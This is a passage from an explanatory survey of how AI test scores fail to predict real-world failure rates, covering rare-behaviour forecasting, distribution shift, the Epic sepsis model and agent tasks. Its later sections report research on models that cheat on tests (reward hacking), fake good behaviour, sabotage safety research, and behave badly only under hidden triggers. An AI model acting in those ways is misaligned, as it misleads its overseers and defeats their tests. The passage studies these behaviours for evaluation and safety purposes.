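Language models allow another shortcut because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model refuses a dangerous request 499 times and complies once, a test that asks once will almost certainly record a refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the share of harmful answers, here 1 in 500, the prompt's elicitation probability. This probability measures how close the prompt came to causing a failure, even when the usual test finds none.

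A developer may test a few thousand prompts before users send billions. Among those billions there will probably be some with much higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate how high these will be from the way the highest values rise within the test itself. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. They assume that for large $n$

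$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

Here is an invented example. In a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore shrinks $-\ln Q$ by a third, and the same line continues beyond the test:

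| One prompt in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

No prompt in the test comes close to reliably producing a harmful answer, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. An attacker who found that prompt could repeat it until it worked.

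Many prompts with a small individual risk can also create a large combined risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 86%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk separately, because a defence that blocks only the worst prompts would do little to reduce it.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of answers. Their forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast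 the worst of 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very inaccurate.

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores instead of following the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. This is a good argument for looking at the extremes directly, because typical prompts contain little information about the worst ones.

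Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic check, sampling whole answers and looking for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions a developer gives a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability of the worst choice was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when none of the instructions in the test had made the model more likely than not to choose badly, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

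The forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would be a millionfold increase, and Jones and colleagues could not check their forecasts at that scale. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not test the forecasts under distribution shift. In real use, attackers change their prompts when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for it. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have since compared forecasts with their models' behaviour after release, but they forecast how often known misbehaviours occur, not the worst response to any prompt.

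Jones and colleagues contrast extrapolation with a direct search for prompts that cause failures. A search can find a prompt so contrived that no user would write it, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place. Extrapolation avoids contrived prompts by using those that people are expected to send, but it only works if the test includes enough of the prompts most likely to cause failures to show the trend. A developer might reasonably use search to decide what to fix and extrapolation to decide how many users to admit.

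### What only volume can provide

The methods above all depend on data from ordinary use. Feng and colleagues could calculate their weights only because earlier projects had recorded normal driving on a large scale. One of their two sources covers 34.9 million miles. Without such records, nobody would know whether drivers cut in one time in 1,000 or one time in 100,000, and the estimated crash rate could be wrong by the same factor of 100.

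Large random samples also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Suppose a customer-service chatbot gives wrong refunds whenever a message mentions two currencies, which happens once in 10,000 messages. In 100,000 random messages, the developer should see about ten of these failures. In 1,000 difficult messages written by experts, the developer will see none unless one of the experts happened to think of currencies. Experts are good at extending the list of known problems, especially when they have records of old failures, but a random sample can expose a problem without anyone having to think of it first.

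This advantage is limited because a random test will probably miss very rare failures. If the two currencies appeared once in 10 million messages, a test of 100,000 messages would have a 1% chance of including them. A service with 10 million messages a day would then make this mistake about once a day, and the developer would probably learn of it from a customer complaint. Extrapolation or a guided search is usually the only practical way to anticipate, before release, failures that are too rare for a random test but common enough to occur in use.

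The natural mix of cases also matters, as Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs showed. Importance sampling can restore that mix when the weights are known, but many collections of "challenging" cases have no record of how common each case is. A score on such a collection can show whether a new version handles those cases better, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate in use.

High-volume testing has another advantage that weighting the chosen cases can't restore. Chosen cases tend to be short and separate, while real use is continuous. A car may handle one sudden cut-in and still fail when two follow each other, because avoiding the first puts it in the path of the second. Feng and colleagues found crashes of this kind in their long simulated drives. An agent that fixes each of 50 difficult bugs in a fresh copy of the code may likewise fail on the sixth bug in a row, after its first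 five fixes have changed the files. Testers can build such long sequences on purpose, but they first need to know which ones occur.

The best way to divide a fixed budget between random and hard cases depends on what the tester already knows. Early on, random cases are very useful because they show how people use the system and which situations cause trouble. Once the frequent failures are fixed, most random cases only confirm what the tester has already seen, and each additional hard case provides more new information. Some random testing is still sensible throughout, because the list of hard cases is never complete.

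### Rare cases in training

Developers also use rare cases to train systems, which raises different problems from testing. Liu and Feng argue that the curse of rarity slows training too. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and the training program estimates the direction of each one from a batch of examples. Most driving examples involve no danger, so on average they push the network neither toward avoiding crashes nor away from it. They still add random noise to the estimates, which can obscure the effect of the few dangerous examples.

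Their theorem compares an estimate from all the data with one that keeps only the safety-critical part. Both give the right direction on average. If a fraction $\rho$ of the examples are critical, the variance of the estimate from all the data is at least $1/\rho$ times as large:

$$\text{variance}_{\text{all data}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\times\text{variance}_{\text{critical data only}}$$

If one example in a million is critical, removing the rest reduces the variance at least a millionfold. This result is for an idealised case and was not measured on a trained car. It assumes that ordinary examples contribute exactly nothing on average and that critical examples are no noisier than the others. The first assumption may be close to true for a car that already drives well and only has to learn to avoid crashes, but it would be false for a car that still has to learn from ordinary driving how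 to stay in its lane.

Deciding which examples are critical is hard. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone would not be enough, because the network also needs examples of near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even in a recorded crash, the first minute may be uneventful and show nothing about how to avoid the crash.

A distorted mix of scenarios is also more dangerous in training than in testing, where testers can correct for it afterwards by weighting the results. Without such a correction, a car trained mostly on sudden cut-ins may learn to brake hard in normal traffic, as if every nearby car were about to cut in. Liu and Feng warn that overestimating how often other drivers behave dangerously makes a car too conservative, while underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

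Once a developer trains a system on the failures that testers have found, its success on those cases is weak evidence about other cases. Such failures are still a tempting source of rare training cases, and Shuo Feng, one of the researchers behind the adversarial traffic, expected the same virtual drivers to speed up both training and testing. Uesato and colleagues saw the problem when, as a simple alternative to their guided search, they replayed every starting position from which the humanoid had fallen during training. One of their five agents had learned to handle all of those positions, so the replay found no falls, but the agent still fell from others.

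Even training that really removes a weakness makes the old test less useful. Suppose the developer of the system at the start of this section retrains it, and its failure rate in hard cases drops from 2% to 0.01%. The overall rate falls from about 21 failures per million uses to 1.1, and ordinary cases now cause 91% of the remaining failures. Another 1,000 hard cases would have only about a one in ten chance of producing a failure. To learn more about the overall rate, the tester would have to find out which ordinary cases still fail. A random test would need about 900,000 cases to find one failure.

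## The same model scored on familiar and unfamiliar data

Researchers can measure how well a test score carries over to new conditions by testing a model on new data without retraining it. Any difference in its failure rate then comes from the new data or from how people graded the answers. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with image classifiers, which are easy to test in large numbers.

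### A rebuilt test set

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard test measures how often a model correctly names the object in a picture. By 2019 developers had been tuning models against the same test pictures for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 pictures by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers on the same platform to check them using the same instructions. They also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, then ran existing models on the old and new tests.

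Every model did worse on the new tests. The last column below divides each model's new failure rate by its old one.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Failure rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet, the best on the old test | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
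| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.9 |

The models' ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, PyramidNet stayed first. On ImageNet, AlexNet stayed 64th and PNASNet slipped from first to third. The ImageNet results fit a straight line well, with new accuracy equal to about 1.11 times old accuracy, minus 20.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69, so a model that scored one point higher than another on the old test scored, on average, about 1.7 points higher on the new one.

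The best models therefore tended to lose the fewest points, but in the table their failure rates grew by the largest factors. A developer who expected PyramidNet to fail on 1.6 pictures in 100 would have seen it fail on 4.5.

Chance can't explain such drops, because it would rarely move a score on 10,000 pictures by more than a point. Over-tuning to the old test is also an unlikely cause, since it should have hurt the newest models most, and they lost the fewest points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to the old level. The best ImageNet model's failure rate had risen by more than half, even though the researchers had tried hard to copy the old test's distribution.

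### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern under larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar data, drawn from the same source as the training data, and on unfamiliar data. Each dot in their plots is one model, with its accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on unfamiliar data on the vertical axis.

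They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. This spreads out the models near 100%, which would otherwise be bunched in a corner of the plot.

For many shifts, the dots fell close to a straight line. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when every dot lies on the line, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved its dot along the line.

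Such a line lets a tester predict which of two models will do better in the new conditions, but predicting their actual accuracy requires knowing where the line is. It usually lies below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, and the familiar test doesn't show how far below. Finding it takes labelled examples from the new conditions, so the line is less useful for forecasting a failure rate than for deciding whether raising the familiar score is likely to improve performance elsewhere.

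The level matters more as models improve. Suppose the line passes through 50% on both axes and has a slope of 0.7, a value Miller and colleagues used in a simulation:

| Failure rate on familiar data | Failure rate on unfamiliar data | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |

A hundredfold drop in the failure rate on familiar data produces only a twelvefold drop on unfamiliar data. The ranking stays the same, but the familiar failure rate predicts the unfamiliar one less and less well. Extrapolating such a trend to failure rates of one in a million would be guesswork.

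The general error bound described earlier, under statistical theory, allows a wide band of outcomes and doesn't explain why the dots form a line. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does. Two classes of data form two round clouds in a space of $d$ dimensions, each with spread $\sigma$, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$. It also adds a displacement of size $\beta$ in a random direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

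$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The left side is a model's distance from a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The right side shrinks as $d$ grows, because in a space of many dimensions a random displacement is nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier uses, so it hardly affects the classifier. This argument fails if someone picks the direction after studying the model, as an attacker would.

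The theory also requires the clouds to keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the pictures, but 0.44 with plain random noise, even though that is a simple change to a picture.

### Shifts that break the line

The satellite images come from WILDS, the collection of shifted datasets introduced in the first section. Results on two other WILDS datasets fit a line less well. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, R² was 0.88 among models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 among the others, and the two groups followed different lines.

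On Camelyon17, a set of tissue samples that may contain breast cancer, models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar data did not fall along a clear line. The unfamiliar samples came from a new hospital with its own staining and imaging methods. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. Their ordinary scores would therefore give a hospital almost no help in choosing among them.

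Models that score higher on familiar data can even score lower on unfamiliar data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each. They varied the random starting point and the number of passes through the data to produce 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the classifiers that did better on data from familiar hospitals did slightly worse on data from the new one. The trend was much clearer in a second group of classifiers, which the researchers had pushed to rely on different features.

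This pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues followed the method of earlier studies. They kept only the classifiers with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, and the dots formed a vertical line. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. In two of these, the training stage with the best familiar score often did not have the best unfamiliar score. Developers commonly keep the version that scores highest on familiar data, so they could discard one that does better on unfamiliar data.

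Combining their own results with an earlier survey, Teney and colleagues describe five shapes that the plot can take:

| Shape | Their explanation | What a higher familiar score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild | A higher unfamiliar score |
| Vertical line | Several learned rules fit the familiar data equally well | Nothing, because the familiar scores are nearly equal |
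| Flat line near the bottom | The shift is severe | Failure anyway |
| Scattered dots | Several rules fit, and the task is hard to learn | Very little |
| Falling line | The familiar data reward a misleading clue | A lower unfamiliar score |

A tester who has only the scores on familiar data cannot tell which row applies. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to produce the last row's negative correlation.

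### Equal scores, different rules

A network trained to spot skin cancer came to rely on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious patches of skin. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to illustrate a conflict between scoring well on a test and working well in practice. The ink helped to identify cancer in the training pictures, so the highest-scoring model had to use it. Every well-trained model would therefore rely on a cue that is missing in patients no doctor has examined.

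They study a different problem, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test. These models may have learned different rules, and nothing in the procedure favors the right rule.

Suppose two training runs produce two stop-sign detectors, one that relies on the octagonal shape and one that relies on the colour red. Of 10,000 test signs, 9,990 are clean red octagons, five have faded, and five have leaves over their edges. The shape detector misses the five signs with leaves and the colour detector misses the five faded ones, so both score 99.95%. In a sunny city where a tenth of the signs have faded, the shape detector still works, but the colour detector misses one sign in ten.

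A larger test of the same kind would leave the two detectors tied, because almost every sign in it would fit both rules. Reweighting fails because of the same lack of overlap. The detectors failed on different signs, which is a warning, but someone has to look at the ten mistakes individually to see it.

D'Amour and colleagues checked for underspecification in working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and patient records. They retrained models while changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. In every application, the ordinary scores stayed level between runs, but the results of stress tests, which use inputs chosen to show how a model decides, varied. Teney and colleagues cite copies of the language model BERT that scored alike on an ordinary test of logical inference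 but very differently on one designed to expose shortcuts.

The stress tests took three forms. For a stop-sign detector, a tester could report the score on faded signs separately, run the detector in another city, or recolour one picture and see whether the answer changes. The third test gives the most direct evidence about the rule the detector uses, but only for a clue the tester has thought of.

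Underspecification weakens the usual assumption that a retrained model can safely replace the old one if it gets the same score. A developer who retrains the stop-sign detector every month might get a model that uses the shape rule in May and one that uses the colour rule in June. Both versions would score the same on the ordinary test, so the developer would have to repeat the stress tests for each new version.

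### Newer models

Recent studies of image classifiers still find a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, with limits similar to those found earlier. *CNS-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark that applies gradually stronger disturbances to pictures, found that models with higher accuracy on familiar pictures also had higher accuracy on disturbed ones. Larger models did better on disturbed pictures, which *CNS-Bench* attributes to their higher accuracy on familiar ones. In one model family, larger models did slightly worse on disturbed pictures than smaller models with the same accuracy on familiar pictures.

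High accuracy is a weaker sign that a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs, which matters for any system that must stop when it leaves its operational design domain. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested this ability in 56 image models. The ability improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of a standard network, and then declined very slightly. Many of the weaker models had been specially trained to resist attacks, which might explain part of the early rise.

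Outsiders seldom know what a language model was trained on, so it is hard for them to tell which data is familiar to it. Researchers can still compare how different tests rank models. *Benchmark^2* (2026) does this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Two collections of competition mathematics had a tau of 0.99, so they ranked nearly every pair in the same order. AIME 2024, a harder contest, had values of about 0.62 to 0.71 with the other mathematics tests, so between one in seven and one in five pairs were in opposite orders. AIME 2024 is also a small test, so chance probably caused some of these reversals.

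Difficulty and unfamiliarity can also affect a model differently. *OODBench* (2026) tested image question-answering models on hard pictures from a standard collection and on out-of-distribution pictures. Losses on a random sample of the hard pictures had a correlation above 0.9 with losses on the full hard set, but losses on the hard pictures had a correlation of −0.65 with losses on the out-of-distribution pictures. A developer who adds harder versions of familiar cases to a test may therefore learn little about how a model will handle unfamiliar ones.

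### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Hospitals have made this comparison with a sepsis model already in use. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

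Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 for the same model over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

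Some of the gap came from different definitions. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard if it recognises patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a more clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

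The fall to 0.63 therefore came with both new patients and a stricter standard, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. Outside studies of the first model also got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The third column below gives the alert threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100, at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

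| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's figure was a good predictor, though slightly too low for two of the four health systems. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But each health system had adjusted the new model to its own past patients before using it, so the data were more familiar than in 2021. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore early scores for patients without a blood count, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site.

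As with the image classifiers, the rankings carried over better than the scores themselves. The model could rank patients by risk at all four sites, but a threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The patients also differed between sites. The typical encounter at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours, and patients who soon go home may be easy to rank as low risk.

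### Language models with real users

The data can also change because a different person supplies them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) kept the models and medical problems fixed but let members of the public describe the problems. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

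The trial randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking with a user | Chose the right action, alone |
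|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' final answers were even worse. In every group that used a model, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

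Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and only seven of those users added more later. Users also failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

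Even the ranking of models did not clearly stay the same in conversation. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when it worked alone and most often in conversation, but the differences between models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two simpler tests would have predicted these results. One used 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

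The other test replaced each participant with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real users did. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. In scenarios where simulated users chose the right action 10 points more often, real users did so only 2 to 3 points more often. How often simulated users named a relevant condition had no relationship to how often real users did. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they don't support using simulated patients to find the scenarios where real people will make mistakes.

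The participants were imagining an illness and used models from 2024, so failure rates for real patients using current models may be quite different. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using those models would do better. A model that asked about missing symptoms might help when users send incomplete messages. Higher exam scores would be weak evidence of that skill, because exam questions already include the symptoms needed to answer them.

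## Experiments that move AI agents from easy tasks to harder ones

An agent that has learned the wrong rule can follow it competently for many steps, whereas a classifier that has done so just gives a wrong answer. Researchers study these failures in agents by training an agent in one setting and testing it in another, or by giving it longer and longer tasks.

### A coin that never moved

The clearest demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents became good at getting there, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

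The agents had learned something like "move right" instead of "get the coin". On the original levels, both rules lead to the same place and earn the same reward, so no test on those levels could show which one an agent has learned. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in classifiers.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from capability failures, such as dying or getting stuck. The original levels are a reasonable test of capability, since the agent meets similar obstacles wherever the coin is.

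Even with the coin moved, a test can be misread as showing partial success, because a character heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

A little variety in training helped a lot when the goal was a coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. More variety was needed in a maze, where agents trained with cheese near the top right corner kept heading for the corner unless the cheese's position had varied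 over quite a large area during training.

CoinRun places the coin at the right by default, so the researchers didn't have to add the misleading clue, but they did choose the change that would expose it. The experiment shows that a competent agent with an excellent test record can have the wrong goal. It can't show how often that happens in systems whose designers vary the training more.

### Bad behaviour that spreads, and bad behaviour that hides

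Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can produce bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the wording of the prompts evoked coding. A tester who had checked only the model's code would have expected only bad code.

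Betley and colleagues later built a version whose misbehaviour depends on a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions and answers about personal details, such as a favourite composer, that matched Hitler's biography. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format, which became the trigger. Without that format, the model answered as ChatGPT and behaved well. When Dubiński and colleagues tested such models with the format, 31% of the replies to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler", and 11% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A test without the format could miss this misbehaviour no matter how many questions it included.

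In that experiment, the researchers designed the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues then asked whether triggers also arise by accident when a developer tries to dilute or repair bad training data. They compared standard questions with versions that included a cue from the training data, such as a request to format the answer as Python code.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
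|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea |

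Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed the rate when the cue was present. Training on harmless chats afterwards reduced the rate far more, but not to zero. The cues are not hard cases in the ordinary sense. For example, one question about the sea began with a user who felt bored on a fishing trip.

The researchers put the bad examples into the training data and then wrote cues to match them, so the rates they found can't be read as estimates for commercial models. But the models behaved well on standard questions without being trained to fool a tester. A developer who doesn't know which bad examples slipped into the data would have to guess the cue.

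### Safe in chat, unsafe in agent tasks

Anthropic found a similar gap in a more realistic setting. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the job, such as by making a program appear to pass its tests. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with known loopholes and gave the models hints about them. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models learned to cheat, and also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour.

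The Anthropic researchers next gave these models ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment in chat-like tests fell to zero, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. For example, a model that misbehaved 30% of the time in such a test before the safety training could still have misbehaved 21% of the time afterwards. The agent tasks were probably harder than the chats, but they were also less like the safety training, so either difference could explain the remaining misalignment.

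A remedy called inoculation prompting worked better. The developer tells the model during training that exploiting the loopholes is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat at the tasks, but apparently no longer associates cheating with being a bad assistant. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. How the permission is introduced seems to matter, because misalignment persisted, especially in agent tests, when the researchers added the permission to finished episodes and trained on the result.

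Independent replications have had mixed results with inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never cheated. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tried. In smaller experiments with a different kind of training, Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculating instruction can itself become a trigger for misalignment.

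Jose and Stastny's main experiment suggests that interviewing a model can give false reassurance about how it will behave after learning to cheat. Before training the model on coding problems, they gave it about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers then supported this view in direct questions, in debates and when it judged its own cheating. After it learned to cheat, however, its misalignment scores across runs were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without being given the documents.

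"Natural" in Anthropic's title means that nobody trained the models to sabotage anything, though the researchers did supply the loopholes and the hints. Their experiment shows that safety training can fix a model's behaviour in chat tests while leaving much of the problem in agent tasks. Incident reports, covered later, address how often agents misbehave in real work.

### How small errors add up

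Agent tasks also tend to be long, and length alone can turn a high success rate into a low one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model in which an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and no mistake can be repaired. The agent then completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. With 99% accuracy per step, it would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

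| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Under these assumptions, the success rate per step exactly determines the success rate on long tasks, but a test of single steps has to measure the per-step rate very precisely. An agent that succeeds on 98% of steps completes a 100-step task only 13% of the time, compared with 61% for an agent that succeeds on 99.5%. A test of a few hundred separate steps could easily fail to distinguish these two per-step rates.

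The assumptions can also fail. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, but Sinha and colleagues found models that did worse. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of their numbers. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have an even chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, fell below even odds within 15 turns.

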